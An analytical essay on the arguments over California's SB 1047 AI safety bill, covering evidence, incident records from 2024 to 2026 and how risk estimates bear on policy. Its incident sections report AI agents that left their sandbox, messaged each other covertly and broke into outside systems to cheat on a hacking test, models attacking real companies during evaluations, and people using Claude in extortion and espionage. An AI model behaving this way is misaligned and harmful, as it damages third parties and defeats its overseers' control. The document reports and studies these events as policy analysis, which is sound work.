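To defend open models, Lofgren cited *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department. President Biden had ordered the report to examine the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. The NTIA collected 332 public comments, held two public events and reviewed existing research. It published the report a week before Lofgren wrote her letter.

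Lofgren accurately told Wiener that NTIA had advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them at this time. In its own fact sheet, NTIA (2024) described the report as a call for monitoring but not for mandatory restrictions. But in the preceding sentence of her letter, Lofgren allowed that the dangers of open models might justify the bill's precautions, then wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise". NTIA had concluded that the evidence was "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate, so it had not found that precautions were unnecessary.

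The agency made one unqualified statement about weapons, writing that no current models, open or closed, "offer uplift on these tasks" (useful extra help) compared with information on the internet. This directly supports what Lofgren said about mass casualties, although she cited the report only on open models. The agency was less sure elsewhere in the same discussion, where it called the comparison between open models and other sources of information "unclear" and noted that earlier tests might not have covered every available model. It also expected that future models might be more dangerous, particularly if they became much better at reasoning in several steps or were trained on specialized data about weapons.

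The agency called the added risk of cyberattacks from open models uncertain and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. Hackers already had free tools and might not bother to switch. But one of Meta's open models "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details. That is a real misuse, though small compared with the damage SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

There is a further difficulty in using the report against the bill. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

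- It was greater for open models than for closed ones.
- It was greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines.
- It came from future open models, over and above those already released.

Under the first condition, a danger that open and closed models pose equally does not count. That makes sense for an agency deciding whether to treat open models differently. But SB 1047 covered both kinds, and it measured marginal risk by comparing a model with information people could get without it. If every frontier model could help equally with making a nerve agent, NTIA would have recorded no marginal risk from openness, even though the bill's authors would have had good reason to worry. NTIA itself warned that the existence of unsafe closed models would not make it wise to release an equally unsafe open one.

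The agency advised the government to gather evidence by encouraging standards and, if appropriate, "compelling audits, disclosures, and transparency", for both open and closed models. SB 1047 would have required audits and the publication of safety protocols, so it would have produced some of the evidence that Lofgren wanted legislators to wait for. She could still have objected that this was a job for the federal government.

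NTIA also saw a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, when nobody could take the weights back.

### The study of emergent abilities

NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups, including the Chamber of Progress, TechFreedom and the Bay Area Council, went further than Lofgren in a letter to Newsom, telling him that the harms SB 1047 addressed were "entirely theoretical". The copy in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) is dated 27 August, a day before the Assembly vote.

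The coalition first argued that nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause a mass-casualty event. This was true, and it is the simplest form of the objection that the harms were speculative. But the absence of such an event with the models released so far is weak evidence about the future, because the disaster would be rare and the technology is only a few years old. The coalition also quoted only the weapons part of the definition of critical harm and left out cyberattacks.

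The coalition then cited the "latest independent academic research", which it said had concluded that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so posed no existential threat to humanity. The claim about language models comes from the opening line of a press release by the University of Bath (2024), which the coalition had found on ScienceDaily. Researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, led by Iryna Gurevych, presented the study at a leading conference on language processing that August.

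The study concerned "emergent abilities", a term Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had used in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* for abilities that larger models have but small ones lack, and that can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models. Such abilities matter for safety because a developer might train a larger model and find that it could do something dangerous that earlier models had shown no sign of.

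Gurevych's team gave models unfamiliar tasks and ran thousands of experiments to find out what explained their success. The researchers concluded that the models could do these tasks through in-context learning (following instructions and examples in the prompt), together with memory and skill with language, so there was no need to assume any new ability. The team found no sign of complex reasoning emerging on its own.

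Even if that is entirely right, it has the same limit as LeCun's argument about what language models lack. It counts against the risk that a model will unexpectedly learn to plan and act against people, but not against the harm the coalition had just quoted, a person using a model to make a weapon, because that person would supply the instructions.

The researchers drew a narrower conclusion than the press release's first line did. Gurevych said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence did not support the emergence of complex thinking skills linked to particular threats. She suggested that research should turn to other risks, such as fake news. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath, a co-author, was closer to the coalition's position, saying it would be "premature to enact regulations based on perceived existential threats", though he also wanted to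 address existing misuse such as fraud. Neither discussed biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure in the release.

The release also contained a forecast that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills", which later models proved wrong. The experiments could still be sound for the models the team had tested, but in 2024 the coalition used them to reassure Newsom about models that nobody had built.

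The study was also hard to reconcile with an argument that one of the signers, the Chamber of Progress, had made in March, that nobody could truly know before training what a model would be able to do. According to the press release, the study meant that language models were "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Developers can more easily carry out the assessments the bill asked for if models are predictable, and the study gives little reassurance if they are not.

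In a footnote, Lofgren and Eshoo also wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report of emergent capabilities, and cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. They used the paper fairly, as an example of disagreement among AI safety researchers. It would be weak evidence about the danger, because a model that gradually becomes able to help with a cyberattack ends up as dangerous as one that gains the ability suddenly, although people would have more warning.

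### The replies from Wiener and Encode Justice

Wiener answered Lofgren's first letter on 11 August. He disputed her description of the bill but did not discuss her two main sources, the paper by Kapoor and colleagues and the NTIA report.

He wrote that, whatever people thought of "Terminator" scenarios, existential risks were "not the focus of this legislation". The bill was about models that could help create new pathogens or shut down the electric grid or the banking system, harms he called "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". This was his best point, and the text of the bill supports it.

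Wiener was less convincing when he called the risks "well-documented". His evidence included press reports of experts testing what models knew about biological weapons, and acknowledgments by OpenAI, Anthropic and a federal standards agency that such weapons were a concern. Lofgren had asked for evidence of harm, but these were expectations and some early test results, and included no actual attack. They show that harm was possible, which is a reason to take the risk seriously.

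On present harms, he explained that Congress often packs a whole subject into one large bill, while California's legislature usually takes proposals one at a time. He listed nine other AI bills then before it, on subjects including election deepfakes, sexual images, discrimination by automated systems and the labeling of AI-generated content. About 30 of the session's more than 50 AI bills were still alive. He said some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those bills too. This answered most of Lofgren's complaint, although none of the nine bills, as he described them, dealt with environmental damage or lost jobs.

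Lofgren had said that companies would have to follow guidance that did not exist. Wiener conceded that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not finished the guidance, but pointed to a detailed draft from July. Companies had also promised the White House, and later governments meeting in Seoul, that they would test their models. If legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, he wrote, they would "never enact any legislation at all".

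That exaggerates Lofgren's position, since she had asked for further study, not complete clarity. A legislature can wait for a finished draft without delaying indefinitely. Wiener could have made a stronger argument by citing NTIA's warning, in a report Lofgren herself had cited, that evidence might come only after a model's release.

He also rejected Lofgren's complaint that the bill had moved quickly, noting that he had published an outline eleven months earlier. In response to her argument for leaving the matter to Washington, he wrote that apart from the law on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". Her case for federal action would have been stronger if she could have named a federal law that did what SB 1047 was meant to do.

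Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to Pelosi and the eight members after their letter to Newsom with *Setting the Record Straight*, in which Gandhi told them that Congress could override a state law by passing its own, so they should write one if they disliked California's. He also accused them of a "false dichotomy" between present and future harms. He agreed that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes or civil liberties, which Encode Justice also worked on, but leaving those issues to other laws did not make the bill less effective against the danger it covered.

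Gandhi's use of public opinion was weaker. He cited the 77 percent support in the May poll, whose question mentioned only the dangers. He also claimed that 86 percent of voters nationally believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, but voters' beliefs are not evidence of whether it could.

Gandhi disputed the word "hypothetical" more directly than Wiener had, writing that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". He said that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons and that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with basic web-hacking skills. Neither example was a critical harm as the bill defined it. But tests of this kind could supply the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues had found missing, provided the testers compared what the same person could do with and without a model's help.

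## Tests of AI models and recorded incidents, 2024 to 2026

When California debated SB 1047, few capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can do something dangerous) had compared people working with and without a model's help, and the best-known of these comparisons had found no clear effect. By late 2026 there was much more evidence. AI companies had begun treating their own models as possibly able to help people make weapons. Criminals and spies had used models in real attacks, and models under test had broken into other companies' computers. No published account of these events reports mass casualties or damage near $500 million, the bill's thresholds for critical harm.

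### The studies available in 2024

In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, a US research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, one of the first controlled studies of whether language models help people plan such attacks. They asked small teams of researchers to play attackers and plan a biological attack. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a language model. Experts judged how likely each plan was to work, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. The main comparison included only about a dozen teams, so the study could have missed a modest advantage from using the model.

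OpenAI reported a larger experiment the same month in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about 25 people in each comparison group, a real benefit of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

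Neither study included laboratory work, so the results concern knowledge and planning rather than the ability to make a pathogen. GPT-4 was also ten months old by then. Still, an opponent of the bill could truthfully say in 2024 that the best experiments had found no significant help for attackers. Supporters had weaker evidence. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) quoted one expert tester's impression that the tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year.

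On 12 September 2024, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company rated o1's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "medium". It had rated GPT-4o, its previous leading model, "low" for biological threats. According to OpenAI, o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but it could not give a novice the laboratory skills to do so. OpenAI still rated o1 "low" for cybersecurity.

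OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model rated "medium" but not one rated "high", and o1 met that standard. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had early access to o1 and could not confidently put an upper limit on its capabilities. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 seventeen days after o1's release.

### When developers stopped ruling the danger out

A company's safety framework usually sets danger thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic first used its stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were meant to stop people from using the model to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and called the step precautionary and provisional. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers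 the tests before release and includes the company's first detailed assessment of whether a model might act against its makers' intentions.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "high" capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Several developers released models that year after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the international report. The summary adds that the difficulty of getting materials may still hold attackers back, though it is hard to say by how much.

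The 2024 studies did not find a danger. In 2025 the companies said they could not rule one out, which is a much weaker claim than having shown it, so a skeptic could call the harm unproven in both years. The companies did have a reason not to announce this lightly, since safeguards cost money and can block legitimate biologists.

The evidence on biology became somewhat firmer in 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", the kind of experiment that RAND and OpenAI had run. He added that Anthropic had seen and blocked "potential attempts" to misuse its models for biological weapons. Amodei was defending his company's safety record and gave no figures. He also called the attempts only "potential", and a company that blocks a suspicious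 conversation may never learn what the person would have done.

The ratings for cyberattacks rose later but reached a higher level. In February 2026, OpenAI first treated a model as having "high" cybersecurity capability, again as a precaution. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, built for programming. Anthropic's Mythos had "nation-state-level hacking ability" by March, according to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They campaign against building superhuman AI and cite no test scores to support the phrase, but Amodei listed delaying Mythos among the commercially costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety.

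About two years after OpenAI rated o1 "low" on cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach "critical", the top level on its scale. Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois cited the "critical" rating in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a release from Wiener's office that asked the leading companies to agree on a slower pace of development.

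### Attacks by people who used AI

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used Claude's programming tool in an extortion campaign, stealing data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatening to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000, which is about a thousandth of SB 1047's damage threshold, and demands don't measure actual losses. But the victims included the kind of services that the bill's drafters worried about.

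Three months later, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Claude also made mistakes, and its output sometimes included login details that did not work.

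Anjney Midha of a16z had argued in 2024 that AI might help attackers work faster and on a larger scale but would not change their methods. His claim about methods held up fairly well in this campaign, since the group mostly used ordinary hacking tools. But his argument was less reassuring about the result, because one small team could now run many intrusions at once.

Both accounts came from Anthropic, whose product the attackers had used. The company had an interest in showing that it caught offenders, and outsiders could not check the 80 to 90 percent figure because only Anthropic could see the conversations.

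### Models that acted outside their instructions

The most serious incident on record began inside OpenAI. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) got out of the isolated computers where OpenAI trained and tested them. In May 2026 the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, though many of them were supposed to work alone. They also found a way to reach the internet through the store. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the agents got out again within days.

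The agents were taking a hacking test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Unable to solve them honestly, the agents looked for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against finding the solution.

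The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, not to damage the company. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading software would require more, so days of intrusion gained them nothing. Their motive makes the incident less sinister but not obviously safer, since a break-in can harm a company just as much without malice.

OpenAI missed its chances to stop the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what that activity meant. An alert on 19 July led the company to investigate, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI wrote that its customers' data was unaffected and called the incident a "warning shot". It also delayed the release of Astra while it reviewed its safety practices, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw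 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. The test instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

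The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 reasoned correctly that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then talked itself out of the idea. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
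- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic saw a hopeful pattern here, because the newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three incidents were not an experiment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, compared with roughly one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI tested one powerful model with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to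 its publicly released models, while Anthropic's review covered many kinds of test over many months. Neither rate is a good measure of how often such actions occur when ordinary customers use a model.

The next disclosure reached beyond hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, covers four kinds of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
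- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access check
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins and their real-world impact minimal. They still count against the view that a model misbehaves only when someone orders it to hack.

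### The four critical harms compared with the record

By late 2026 the evidence for the bill's four kinds of critical harm was uneven.

| Critical harm in the bill | Nearest evidence by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with mass casualties | Developers unable to rule out help for novices; worrying trials; blocked attempts | Demonstrated precursors, but no recorded attack |
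| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Extortion of health care providers and emergency services; state espionage | Recorded incidents below the threshold |
| Crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other organizations | Recorded incidents below the threshold |
| Other harms of comparable severity | None | None |

The evidence in the first row is almost entirely about biology, since the trials and blocked attempts that Amodei described concerned biological weapons. Precursors in this row are also the hardest to interpret, because the later tests did not refute Lofgren and Eshoo's point that an attacker still needs physical tools and materials.

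For the second kind of harm, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the known attacks stole data but did not shut anything down. Stealing a hospital's records is loosely a crime against critical infrastructure, but it falls far below the bill's threshold. No one knows whether attackers will eventually cause harm on that scale.

The third kind has changed most since 2024, when people who called the bill science fiction usually meant machines acting on their own. The Hugging Face agents did much of what critics had thought implausible. They worked together without permission, got past controls that their makers had set up, and did things that would be crimes if a person did them on purpose. METR's president testified about such incidents on 30 September 2026 at a US Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).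 But no published account reports damage anywhere near $500 million.

The fourth item was a catch-all, so an empty row is no surprise.

### The prediction of a mistake "within a year"

Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell had expected the next generation of models to make it clearer that rejecting the bill's basic measures would be a mistake. They were roughly right about the models. By 7 August 2025, a year after their letter, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released systems with extra safeguards because the companies could no longer rule out that these systems would provide serious help with biological weapons.

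This did not settle whether the veto was a mistake. Nobody had suffered a critical harm in that year. An opponent of SB 1047 could argue that the law was unnecessary because both companies had taken precautions without it. A supporter could answer that a less careful company was free to take none. The professors' case looked considerably better after July 2026, but that was nearly two years after the veto.

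It's also unclear how much the bill would have helped. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, and SB 1047 did not require a developer to assess a model for critical harm before using it only for training or testing. The bill's rules on protecting a model and shutting it down would have applied from the start of training, if the model was large enough to be covered. But OpenAI could already stop the agents' test runs once it understood what was happening. No one there had put the warning signs together, and a legal duty to report incidents might have given the company more reason to look.

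### Test results, self-grading and METR's reviews

A skeptic can still object that most of this evidence comes from tests. Anthropic noted in a later set of case studies that models had chosen blackmail, corporate espionage and even murder in scenarios that researchers invented, and nobody was harmed. The company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. The real break-ins also took place during exercises, in which people had told a model to hack something and had switched off the usual protections. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior in its first three incidents. This is a good reason not to use the rate of such behavior in a hacking exercise to predict how often it will occur in public use, though the incidents also show that an exercise can hurt people outside it.

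Developers also assess their own incidents, and their assessments can change. In July 2026, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its makers intend. Its researchers later edited a record of one incident to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. By September, Anthropic was calling its models' actions "misaligned". It described the misalignment as narrow in scope because the models had never strayed from their assigned exercises and had sometimes tried to stop. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, pointed out that the company had also sent Congress a letter blaming the misconfiguration, which it later walked back.

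AI companies can also change the thresholds by which they are rated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Such updates make it hard for outsiders to compare one year's rating with the next, though there may be good technical reasons for them, since early thresholds were often vague. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". She argued that companies did not make standardized claims that anyone could check, and that models might simply have learned to do well on alignment tests.

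METR has come closest to providing an outside check. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside four companies, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October it examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had put a similar risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

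Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Their review is the best evidence on the skeptics' side, because METR has no product to sell and has often criticized the companies. But the reviewers agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

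The review was also fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

If a model is judged safe because it cannot yet do much harm, that judgment has to be made again for every stronger model, and in 2026 those were arriving every few months. METR had wider access to Anthropic's private data for its next review, which covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

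## How likely a harm must be to justify a law

METR agreed in 2026 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but even a low risk can justify a law if the possible loss is large and the precautions impose little burden. Opponents who called SB 1047's harms speculative rarely said how likely a harm had to be before a legislature could act on it, and supporters rarely did either.

### Comparing a precaution with the loss it prevents

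A common way to judge a precaution is to compare its cost with the loss it would prevent on average. Let p be the chance of a disaster in a given year, L the loss it would cause, and r the fraction of that chance that the precaution removes. The precaution saves p × r × L a year on average, and it passes this test if that is more than its yearly cost, C.

For illustration, suppose a disaster has a yearly probability p, and a rule costing $5 million a year would halve it (r = 0.5). If the disaster would do $500 million of damage, the bill's threshold, the rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost when p is above 2 percent, because 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 million is $5 million. If the damage would be $10 billion, p only has to be above 0.1 percent.

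| Yearly cost of the rule | Chance needed for a $500 million loss | Chance needed for a $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2% | 0.1% |
| $50 million | 20% | 1% |
| $500 million | No chance is high enough | 10% |

Many opponents worried less about tests and audits, which seem very unlikely to cost $500 million a year, than about models that companies would never release and start-ups that nobody would found. If those losses did come to $500 million a year, the rule would cost more than it saved against the smaller disaster, even if that disaster were certain, because it would save only $250 million.

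Two legislators could therefore agree about the danger and still vote differently. Anthropic, for example, believed in the danger but did not support the July version of the bill. Neither side published the numbers needed to weigh the danger against the bill's costs. Wiener's office gave no probability of harm, and the consultants who predicted an exodus of companies gave no estimate of compliance costs.

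The calculation also treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million, though people who buy insurance pay extra to avoid large losses. It also leaves out who would bear the costs and the damage. Developers would bear most of the compliance costs, but other people would suffer most of the damage, so without a law a developer has too little reason to take the precaution.

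### Extinction estimates and narrower ones

The extinction figures from the survey of AI researchers cannot serve as p because they cover all future AI over a long period, not one developer's model. They overstate p because one model accounts for only part of the total danger, but they also understate it because a $500 million cyberattack is far more likely than extinction, and nobody knows which error is larger. The survey also does not include an estimate of r, the part of the risk that a law like SB 1047 would remove.

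Researchers have since estimated narrower risks. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported how likely 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters thought it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments.

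The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk in that world was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against tricks that defeat their safety training, and if DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. These safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk, which is an estimate of r. But SB 1047 did not require private weights or regulate DNA suppliers, so its own r would probably have been lower.

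Most of these forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. They did not expect it to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated p and L together for attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus. Righetti broke the risk into factors, such as how many people could make the virus, how many would try and how often an epidemic would follow. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. That would mean about 12,000 more deaths a year on average, which Righetti valued at roughly $100 billion.

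A precaution that prevented just 1 percent of this added loss would be worth $1 billion a year, more than the highest cost in the table above. But the estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the risk with AI's help runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, and its low end equals the central estimate for the risk without AI. A law that binds one developer also prevents little if the attacker can use another company's model.

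Forecasters can at least revise narrow estimates like these in light of evidence. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether language models improved people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak after seeing the results. Their estimates also moved closer together after they saw one another's forecasts. It is hard to think of a trial that would give forecasters similar evidence about human extinction.

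### Whether probability estimates should guide policy

The best-known case against using such numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor was also the lead author of the paper on open models that Lofgren cited against the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic.

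One way to estimate the probability of a harm is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but AI has never driven humanity extinct and nothing else is similar enough to count. Another is to reason from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often a large one should occur. No such theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and their judgments vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

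People usually judge forecasters by their records, but this does not work for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers a thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

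They also argued that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that it cannot give one if its forecasters cannot explain their numbers. They warned against reasoning like Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide what a person does. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, then any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice to prevent it, and the calculation is useless.

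Their case is strong against extinction estimates but applies less well to SB 1047, which covered harms starting at a finite $500 million and included cyberattacks, which have a long history. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, noted that break-ins to computer systems are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. Nobody has comparable statistics on attacks by much more capable models, so past cases are only a partial guide.

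Defenders of such estimates reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgment. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already argued this against a broader objection in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. An expert who calls a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely" might mean 5 percent or 25 percent, and a space agency might plan differently for each. The vague word does not make the expert's opinion better founded, and it makes the opinion harder to compare with other people's. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agreed that one-off events can have probabilities, but they objected to basing policy on numbers that nobody could justify.

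A decision not to act also depends on a probability. In the illustration above, a legislator who rejects the $5 million rule is acting as if the chance of a $500 million disaster were below 2 percent. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed a related problem with their claim that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they could be so sure.

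They themselves advised governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Parts of SB 1047 nearly meet this standard. Protecting a model's weights from thieves is worthwhile even if the model is harmless, because the weights are valuable property. The yearly audits are harder to defend by this standard, since their main purpose was to check precautions against disasters.

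Alexander conceded that a probability does not show how much its author knows. Someone may give a 50 percent chance of heads both for a coin they have tested and for one they know nothing about. He thought this was fine, since anyone who wants to know more can ask. In policy debates, people often repeat the number without asking.

Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a remedy that uses two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. Belief is the extent to which the evidence supports rolling a star, which is 1/6 because you know of one star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three sides you haven't seen could also have stars. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you saw had a star. The gap between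 Belief and Plausibility measures how much you don't know.

An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent may have full evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest against. Another expert could give the same 25 percent with almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent. If the $5 million rule needs a chance above 2 percent, the first expert's estimate easily justifies it. The second expert's justifies it if the legislator uses the 25 percent or the Plausibility, but not if the legislator uses the Belief. A legislator relying on the second expert has good reason to get more information first, and SB 1047's testing and reporting duties would have supplied some.

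### Two arguments that need no number

Supporters also had arguments that seemed to avoid the question of probability. Bengio and colleagues, for example, claimed that companies sure the risks were science fiction should not mind being accountable for them. This works for liability after a disaster, because such a company expects to pay nothing, but not for duties that apply beforehand, because complying with them costs money even if the probability of harm is zero.

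The cost of compliance was also hard to predict. The version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in April 2024 required developers to follow "industry best practices" and standards from several kinds of organization. A business coalition complained that nobody knew which practices or organizations would count, and wanted California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its work. The committee conceded that the wording was arguably too vague. Even a company with a perfectly safe model would have had to pay lawyers to interpret it.

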